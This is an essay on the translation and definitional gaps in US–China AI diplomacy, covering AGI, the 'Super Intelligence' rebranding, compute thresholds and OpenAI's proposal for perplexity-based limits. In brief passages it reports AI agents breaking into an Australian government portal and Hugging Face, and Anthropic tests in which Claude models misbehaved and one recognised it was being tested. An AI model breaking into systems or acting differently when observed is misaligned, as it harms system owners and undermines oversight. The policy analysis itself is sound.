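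National policy on the use of AI supports the sceptics. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government could meet both targets with existing technology. Chan notes that the initiative does not directly mention AGI. Chinese politicians already knew of the idea. Some delegates to the 2023 session of the legislature had cheered for an AGI "moonshot", according to a passage from the newsletter ChinaTalk in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. A year later, most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal.

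Chan also found in February 2026 that Beijing was not acting like a government in a hurry. It was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chip makers, had not taken over Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres to pool their computing power, and was encouraging companies to publish their models, which gives foreign competitors the same access. In April, Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

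These observations are strong evidence against a secret crash programme, but weaker evidence about what the policymakers want or what their words mean. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who expects Chinese teams to copy any technical approach quickly once someone has shown that it works. An official who agreed with Yao could want AGI very much and still see no reason for a crash programme.

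Funding is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A subsidised data centre can train a customer service model or an attempt at AGI, so spending on computing power does not show which is intended. Funding for the study of cognition, with no product in view, is better evidence of an AGI aim. BIGAI receives funding of this kind. Subsidies that depend on opening a local office are evidence against an AGI aim.

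The surrounding wording is usually a better guide to which meaning is intended. A contrast with 专用 (specialised) suggests general-purpose AI, while a comparison with human abilities suggests AGI. By that test, neither passage in the five-year plan commits China to human-level AI. "General AI" is the safest translation of the term in the Chapter 12 clause because it is as ambiguous as the Chinese, though that ambiguity would be a serious problem in a treaty.

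### Two sentences into Chinese and back

Translating two English sentences into Chinese and back shows the problem a treaty drafter faces. The first comes from Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. The second comes from a November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Both are shortened here.

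| English original | Chinese | A possible translation back |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models shall draw up technical documentation. | 通用人工智能模型提供者应编制技术文件。 | Providers of artificial general intelligence models shall draw up technical documents. |
| Congress should fund a programme to acquire an artificial general intelligence capability. | 国会应资助一项旨在获得通用人工智能能力的计划。 | Congress should fund a programme to acquire a general-purpose AI capability. |

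The second translator made no mistake, because both English terms are valid translations of the Chinese. But the first sentence now implies that companies in Europe already supply AI as capable as a person. In the second sentence, Congress is to fund technology that anyone can already use through a chatbot, so the commission's comparison of its programme to the Manhattan Project no longer makes sense.

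The definitions keep their meaning in translation much better than the terms do. Article 3 of the AI Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, with no comparison to people. The commission defined AGI as at least equal to human capabilities in every cognitive domain. Any competent Chinese translation of the AGI definition would contain 人类 (humans), so a translator working back into English would see at once which concept was meant. A drafter could also use the longer term 通用目的人工智能 (目的 means "purpose") for general-purpose AI, and add 达到人类水平的 ("that reaches human level") before the usual term for AGI.

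### What counts as AGI

Experts in both countries disagree about what AGI is, so separate Chinese words for AGI and general-purpose AI would not be enough. Even people within a single Chinese company often have no shared definition, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, which reproduces remarks by Zhu. Zhu thinks most company executives who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the word to raise money.

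Zhu's own definition, in the interview with Yuan, has three conditions. The system must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks. It must find its own tasks by observing its surroundings, as a considerate guest notices dirty dishes. And its own values, not only the data it receives, must drive its decisions. Zhu's example is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl whom Zhu calls the first AGI agent. She began with toys on a table and later moved on to a household and a virtual town.

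Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, defines AGI as a general-purpose system capable of learning, reasoning and adapting across different fields, without reference to human abilities. This is so close to the meaning of general-purpose AI that it hardly matters which of the two English terms a translator chooses. The definition appears in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published by Tsinghua CISS, the centre behind the Chinese AI glossary. Lu describes the American path as "model-centric", with a few companies pushing for ever more capable models, and says China treats AGI as infrastructure to build into the whole economy.

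Lu also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", three months after the five-year plan used 通用人工智能. This can be true only if the plan used the term to mean something other than AGI, so Lu's statement unexpectedly supports the general-purpose reading. Lu is less careful about the United States, and dates its groundwork for AGI to a 2016 White House report. That report said that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. Lu mistakes ordinary US AI policy for a plan for AGI, much as Johnson did with Chinese policy.

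English definitions vary at least as much. Hannas and Chang use a loose one, the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, means a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities", and expects it to lead to AI that surpasses people and improves itself. OpenAI's charter of 2018 has an economic test: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI and put the ChatGPT of the time on its lowest level, so that a general-purpose chatbot was already an early form of AGI. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also called all AI "Super Intelligence", which is a separate problem.)

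If the two governments promised to notify each other before anyone deployed AGI, they could still disagree about which systems required notification, even with a perfect translation of the word. A system that did most office work better than people, but only when given a task, might require notification under OpenAI's definition and not under Zhu's. Tong Tong would require it under Zhu's definition, although it could not do an office job.

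## Super Intelligence: two names for one US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments gave one new forum two names. President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own readout. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". This is the reverse of the problem with AGI and general-purpose AI, which share one Chinese term.

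*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both English texts. The Chinese wording comes from state television's list of eight summit outcomes, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House | State Council, in English | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | 中美人工智能对话 |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" | 同意建立 (agree to establish) |
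| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 | 今年11月 (this November) |
| Channel for | SI incidents | AI incidents | 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) |

The White House wrote as if the dialogue already existed, and the State Council as if the two sides still had to set it up. Both mention a "next" exchange because the two governments had already held one. According to a state radio report, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), they first discussed AI in their trade consultations just before the visit. These differences are minor, but the difference in names matters because the American name already had another meaning.

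### "Respects the US formulation"

On 26 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to comment on the use of 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng, "super intelligence") in place of 人工智能 (AI) in the American account. The ministry's main response was that China attaches importance to the US position and respects the US formulation (中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法). The reply appears in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi.

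The last word, 提法 (tifa), means a way of phrasing something, and in Chinese politics it often refers to an official set phrase. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) translates it as "formulation". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) uses "choice of the term", which makes it a little clearer that the United States alone made the choice.

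The ministry did accept that Washington would use its own name for the joint dialogue, even when announcing joint results, and it did not ask for a correction. China would therefore find it hard to argue later that the SI Dialogue and the AI Dialogue are different bodies.

But China did not promise to use the name itself or endorse it as accurate. 尊重 (respect) is weaker than 同意 (agree) or 接受 (accept). The spokesperson used 人工智能 three times in the answer and 超级智能 not once. The answer ends by suggesting that all parties could "seek consensus" (寻求共识), which would be an odd thing to add if the two presidents had already reached one. (That sentence may be about AI in general and not about its name, so it is only weak evidence.)

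Some of the press nevertheless reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", including Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Other reports were more careful and attributed the claim to the White House: Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), among others.

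The official Chinese texts do not support the claim. None of the eight outcomes concerns a new name. In his own post after the meeting, President Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the name. webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) quotes the post, but its headline overstates this as agreement. Two days after the ministry's answer, China Daily's *Visit charts path to more stability in ties* (2026) still listed "an artificial intelligence dialogue" among the results.

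The new name is therefore best treated as a unilateral statement that the other side has declined to contest. Beijing chose the weaker verb this time and Washington claimed more, the reverse of the 1979 communiqué on Taiwan, in which the Chinese text had the stronger verb and Washington insisted on a weaker one.

### The executive order

Three days after the ministry's answer, Trump made the name official in the US with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). He had already proposed it to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also asked his social media followers to choose between two names, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no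 other consultation.

The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Under that definition, SI is a machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

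This is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. It covers spam filters, satellite navigation apps and software that flags suspicious card payments, none of which is superintelligent. As long as the definition stands, "SI incidents" in the American readout and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one should cover the same events, at least for an American official.

The definition may not last long. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal is known to have been published by 5 December, but the order requires Kratsios only to submit one, not to publish it.

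A new definition of SI could change the scope of the dialogue without any negotiation. If Congress limited SI to the most capable models, China would still count a failure in a bank's fraud-detection software as an AI incident, but the US would no longer count it as an SI incident. The two governments would then understand the purpose of their channel differently, even though neither had changed its readout. Settling the meaning with China would be much easier before Congress writes a definition into law.

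Wiley also warned that federal terminology might diverge from state laws and international standards. California has issued a contrary order, and Newsweek found in December 2026 that usage was mixed. A Chinese negotiator therefore cannot assume that every American document about AI will use the new name, or that those using "SI" all mean the same thing by it.

### "Shall not develop superintelligence"

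Researchers used "superintelligence" long before the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Researchers use the word for a possible future system, and many people who use it want governments to prevent or delay such a system.

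A treaty clause might read: "The parties shall not develop superintelligence." Its effect depends on which meaning applies.

| System | Research usage | The order's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Allowed | Banned |
| A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code | Allowed | Banned |
| A system far better than the best experts in nearly every field, working on goals people set | Banned | Banned |
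| The same system, choosing its own goals | Banned | Arguably allowed |

The last row follows from the phrase "human-defined objectives" in the statute. This reading is strained, because people would presumably have given the system some initial goal. Still, the order's definition fits a spam filter better than it fits the kind of system that worries researchers most.

A drafter writing in English can separate the two meanings with capital letters and a space. The difference disappears in speech and is easily lost in print. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), for example, describes the American dialogue as one on "superintelligence", written as one word without a capital.

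Chinese has neither capital letters nor spaces between words, so 超级智能 has both meanings. It is the title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book, and Chinese-language media also use it for Trump's new name for all AI. Chinese journalists often put the American name in quotation marks, but a treaty could not rely on punctuation to distinguish them. Russian has the same problem, since Xinhua's Russian service (2026) used сверхинтеллект, a normal word for superintelligence. The People's Daily's Japanese edition (2026) happened to avoid the problem by spelling out the English sounds as スーパーインテリジェンス, whereas Japanese researchers usually write 超知能.

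A reading of the agreement that bans spam filters would probably fail in a legal dispute. The Vienna Convention favours a term's ordinary meaning over one side's domestic definition, and no sensible reader would think the two governments had agreed to such a ban.

A clause that makes sense under either reading is more dangerous. If the parties promised to "keep Super Intelligence under human control", an American official following the order would apply the promise to every AI system in use, while a Chinese official who read 超级智能 in the research sense could apply it only to machines that nobody has built. Neither reading is absurd, so a dispute could last for years. Ordinary policy documents have a similar problem. Wiley reports that Kratsios spoke to the UN Security Council about promoting American SI technology, which in a literal Chinese translation would mean that the United States was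 promoting superintelligence.

Some members of Congress are trying to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason (November 2026). It has not become law. The list addresses a weakness of the research definition, which covers a system only once it far surpasses people, when a ban may come too late. But each precursor brings the ban closer to existing technology, and Reason argued in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

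The executive order would not change the bill's meaning, because it does not amend statutes. But if Congress passed the bill and also adopted "Super Intelligence" as the legal name for AI, one federal law would ban superintelligence while others funded research into Super Intelligence.

Having two names need not prevent an agreement, as the United States and Russia also had two names for the Moscow Treaty. Negotiators could attach an agreed statement that "Super Intelligence" in the English text and 人工智能 in the Chinese text mean the same thing. For the other concept, they could drop the label and describe the system, for example as AI that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field (在几乎所有领域远超最优秀人类专家的人工智能). As with AGI, the description is easier to translate accurately than the name. They would still have to decide how far the AI must surpass experts, and in how many fields.

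### The incident channel and the November talks

Even if both sides agreed that SI means AI, the phrase "SI incidents" would still be unclear, because neither readout defines an incident. Before the summit, as Stan reports, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had focused on the channel in the preparatory talks, spoke of "serious incidents". The readouts contain neither limit, and 事件 (shijian) can mean an event of any size. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the English phrase "AI-related incidents", which could include chatbot-assisted fraud.

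The choice of adjective would have mattered in a recent case. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and Australia did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. If the portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have been an AI incident, but the United States could have argued that it was not serious enough to report. (Whether such an event also counts as a loss of control is a separate dispute.)

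The practical arrangements are just as vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Some vagueness may be deliberate, because a government that has promised little can warn the other side without admitting to a breach. But the officials on duty need to know when to use the channel.

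The next exchange was due in November. On the 10th, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two presidents discussed AI there, and Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent afterwards emphasised an agreement to involve humans in military decisions. Neither government is known to have published a record of a separate session, so the leaders' conversation may have been the whole exchange. No agreed term or definition is known to have come out of it. Headlines about the military agreement used both names, with "military AI" at Reuters and "military SI" at Voice of America, which the US government funds.

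Washington's aims for the dialogue are limited. After the September summit Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A shared list of definitions would fall far short of global governance, and the US could accept one without giving China any say over American companies. Still, Kratsios, who is responsible for drafting the American definition of SI, is evidently wary of building much on the talks.

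Bessent also needed a narrower term than SI to describe his plans for the exchange. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing "advanced models before their release", which excludes most of what the order calls Super Intelligence. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, calls these models 大模型, "large models". Large models are not always advanced, since a company can train a large model that performs poorly, or a fairly small one that outperforms it. The same report describes the incident channel as a 风险通报渠道, a channel for giving notice of risks, which would require a warning before anything had gone wrong.

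## Frontier model: a definition by computing power

The advanced models that Bessent wanted to discuss are usually called "frontier models" in English, a term that spread in 2023. In July of that year the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) used it for highly capable models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Three weeks later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models by their abilities relative to other models rather than by danger, as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones.

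In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, defined frontier AI by how its capabilities compare with those of other models. They described it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included some specialised AI that could cause harm.

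The word "today's" would cause trouble in a treaty. If it means the date of signature, the standard is roughly GPT-4, which many cheap models have since overtaken. If the standard moves with time, a model stops being a frontier model once better ones appear, though it is no less dangerous than before. A Chinese model that could do in June what an American one had done in December might never count as a frontier model. Outsiders also cannot tell where the frontier is. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models stronger than anything they had released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

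### Two numbers in three laws

Lawmakers now mostly define frontier models by training compute instead of rank. They measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold appears in state law.

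The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold and two tiers of duties. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this upper tier if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to the Bletchley wording. Article 51 adds a numerical threshold by presuming such abilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

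The supplier may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission may also put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. The European threshold is therefore only a starting point for the Commission's decision. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have no equivalent authority to decide such cases, so more would depend on the threshold itself.

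California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the test for a "large" developer is now based on revenue instead of spending on compute. The law takes effect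 on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | more than 10²⁵ | none |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| New York, as first signed | more than 10²⁶ | compute cost above $100 million |
| New York, as amended | more than 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties |

The revenue test makes sense in a state that regulates companies and wants to spare small ones, but it would work poorly in a treaty. A military laboratory or state-funded institute may have no revenue, and a rival government would worry most about those developers.

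Neither the European nor the Californian figure is known to have changed by early December 2026, but both laws provide for revision. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, much as the chemical weapons treaty lets its members update the schedules. California's technology department must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. Congress could also override the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposes it as written because it would override so much state law.

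### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

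For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California. To cross the Californian threshold at the same size, the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is nearly the same size, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ matches the formula.

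The formula's inputs still need definitions. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with the active parameters, a third of the European threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ with all of them, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is right, because inactive parameters aren't used in the computation, but a treaty that relied on the formula would need to specify which parameters to count.

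Operations also differ in precision. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less precise 8-bit numbers. New York's law simply counts "integer or floating-point operations", so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by about a factor of two.

### Why the same ability needs less compute

Training compute is only a proxy for ability. Better data and training methods can lower the number of operations a model needs, as the law firm Cravath points out. Suppose that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. If a model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, an equally capable model would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after that, which is below the European threshold.

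This has already affected the American threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss highly capable models. McCandlish also argued that because the rules relied on that threshold, they did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That claim is harder to assess, since he conceded that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

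In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international AI agreements that depend on verifying compute. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips, a secret project is easier to hide. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. This correction is fair and makes the problem smaller, but the problem remains because the compute required keeps falling.

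Distillation lowers the count further. A developer trains a small model on a large model's output, so that the small model acquires much of the large one's skill. A model with 30 billion parameters that learned from 2 trillion tokens of that output would need 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the training itself, a hundredth of the 400-billion-parameter model's total. New York's original law also covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law follows California's definition, which has no such clause.

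Reinforcement learning improves a model after its main training on text ("pretraining") by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The six-operations formula does not cover this stage, but California's legal definition does. No definition by training compute covers the computing power a model uses after training, when it spends more time reasoning about each question. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would produce the more capable systems, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning.

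Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Its rules would apply to developers above that threshold that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, that fall would offset the tenfold cut in about two years. Repeated revision is workable when a threshold only determines who must report, but if it limited what a country may build, each revision would have to be negotiated with the side that had just designed a model to fit under the existing limit.

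### 前沿 and 大模型

The Chinese terms 前沿人工智能 (qianyan rengong zhineng) and 前沿模型 (qianyan moxing) are direct equivalents of "frontier AI" and "frontier model". But 前沿 is also the everyday word for "cutting-edge". China's 2021 five-year plan listed AI among the 科技前沿领域 (frontier fields of science and technology), alongside quantum information and brain science. That usage covers the whole field of AI, including a small program that steers a robot arm. A Chinese official could read 前沿人工智能 as "cutting-edge AI" in the same broad sense.

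Chinese journalists tend to use 前沿模型 when they report on American companies, as in the headline of 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). The more common term is 大模型 (da moxing), "large model", which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) uses to explain to general readers how companies train AI.

大模型 is a much wider category. When a research institute under China's science ministry counted the country's large models in 2023, it included those with more than a billion parameters. Training a billion-parameter model, even on 15 trillion tokens, would take only 9 × 10²² FLOP, too little for it to count as general-purpose under the Commission's rough test. If an agreement required countries to report "frontier models" in the English text and 大模型 in the Chinese, China would have promised to report hundreds of systems and the United States a handful.

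Official Chinese documents rarely call models "frontier". The current five-year plan promotes 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). The binding 2023 rules for chatbots and similar services refer to 生成式人工智能 (generative AI). They require a security assessment if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's size. No official Chinese text is known to set a threshold in training compute.

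The frontier label does appear in the 前沿人工智能风险管理框架, or *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. This voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI addresses severe risks to public safety and national security. Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and compare the results with "yellow lines" that call for more caution and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The framework does not use training compute to decide which models it covers, and is closer to the danger-based definition of July 2023 than to the rank-based one governments adopted at Bletchley. This approach avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy, but two laboratories would have to agree on the tests before they could agree on whether a model had crossed a line.

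Some Chinese experts object to the frontier label. Dong (2025) wrote that the American terminology "spotlights Silicon Valley's advanced systems". The remark appears in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, the English version of the article on risk as "strategic gamesmanship". Defining frontier models by rank does have this effect as long as American companies lead. Dong concludes that a unified framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers several governance systems that compete and learn from one another.

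The objection has less force against a definition by compute, which applies to any developer that uses enough chips. The current thresholds would probably even favour China, because DeepSeek's V3 was below both and American companies would therefore do more of the reporting. If Chinese negotiators dislike the word "frontier", they could keep the threshold and rename the category.

### OpenAI's proposal: limits by perplexity

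In November 2026, the debate over how to measure a frontier model shifted from compute to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, researchers run it on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure this after pretraining, before most reinforcement learning.

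Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased November model scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

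OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger base model from the same number of operations.

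Anthropic's reply came on 4 December from its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall ability:

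| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as good. Customers do not choose a model by its loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. By contrast, a developer that made the finished model score lower on an index of ability would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

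His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Among four recent Claude models, those with larger base models misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated tests, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2, which misbehaved least, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

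Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would probably work better than loss alone, but the speedup will be much harder to define than the warheads that START limited alongside missile weight.

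### Who holds the data

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures are not directly comparable because the companies used different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. On Anthropic's scale, Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313. Comparing these figures directly with OpenAI's would lead to the absurd conclusion that Claude 1 was already far below 0.68 in 2023, a level that OpenAI's strongest model had still not reached in November 2026.

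Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment was not hard. A US–China agreement would also need a common test text, with an agreed share of Chinese and English. Someone both governments trusted would have to keep the text secret, because developers could train on a public text to improve their scores.

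The missile negotiators had an easier task because either side could count silos by satellite and estimate a missile's launch weight and speed from its flight tests. Satellites cannot observe a model's parameters, training tokens or loss, but outsiders can estimate the capacity of a data centre. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 25,000 of them would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. However, one training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to distinguish from outside from ten runs of 10²⁵, or from a busy chatbot service.

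Perplexity is even harder to check from outside, because a tester needs access to the base model, and American companies rarely release theirs. Several Chinese developers do publish base models, such as DeepSeek's V3, so anyone can measure the perplexity of those models on any text. Under a perplexity limit, the United States could therefore check many of China's published models, but China would have to trust the American figures. Neither country could check a model that the other kept secret.

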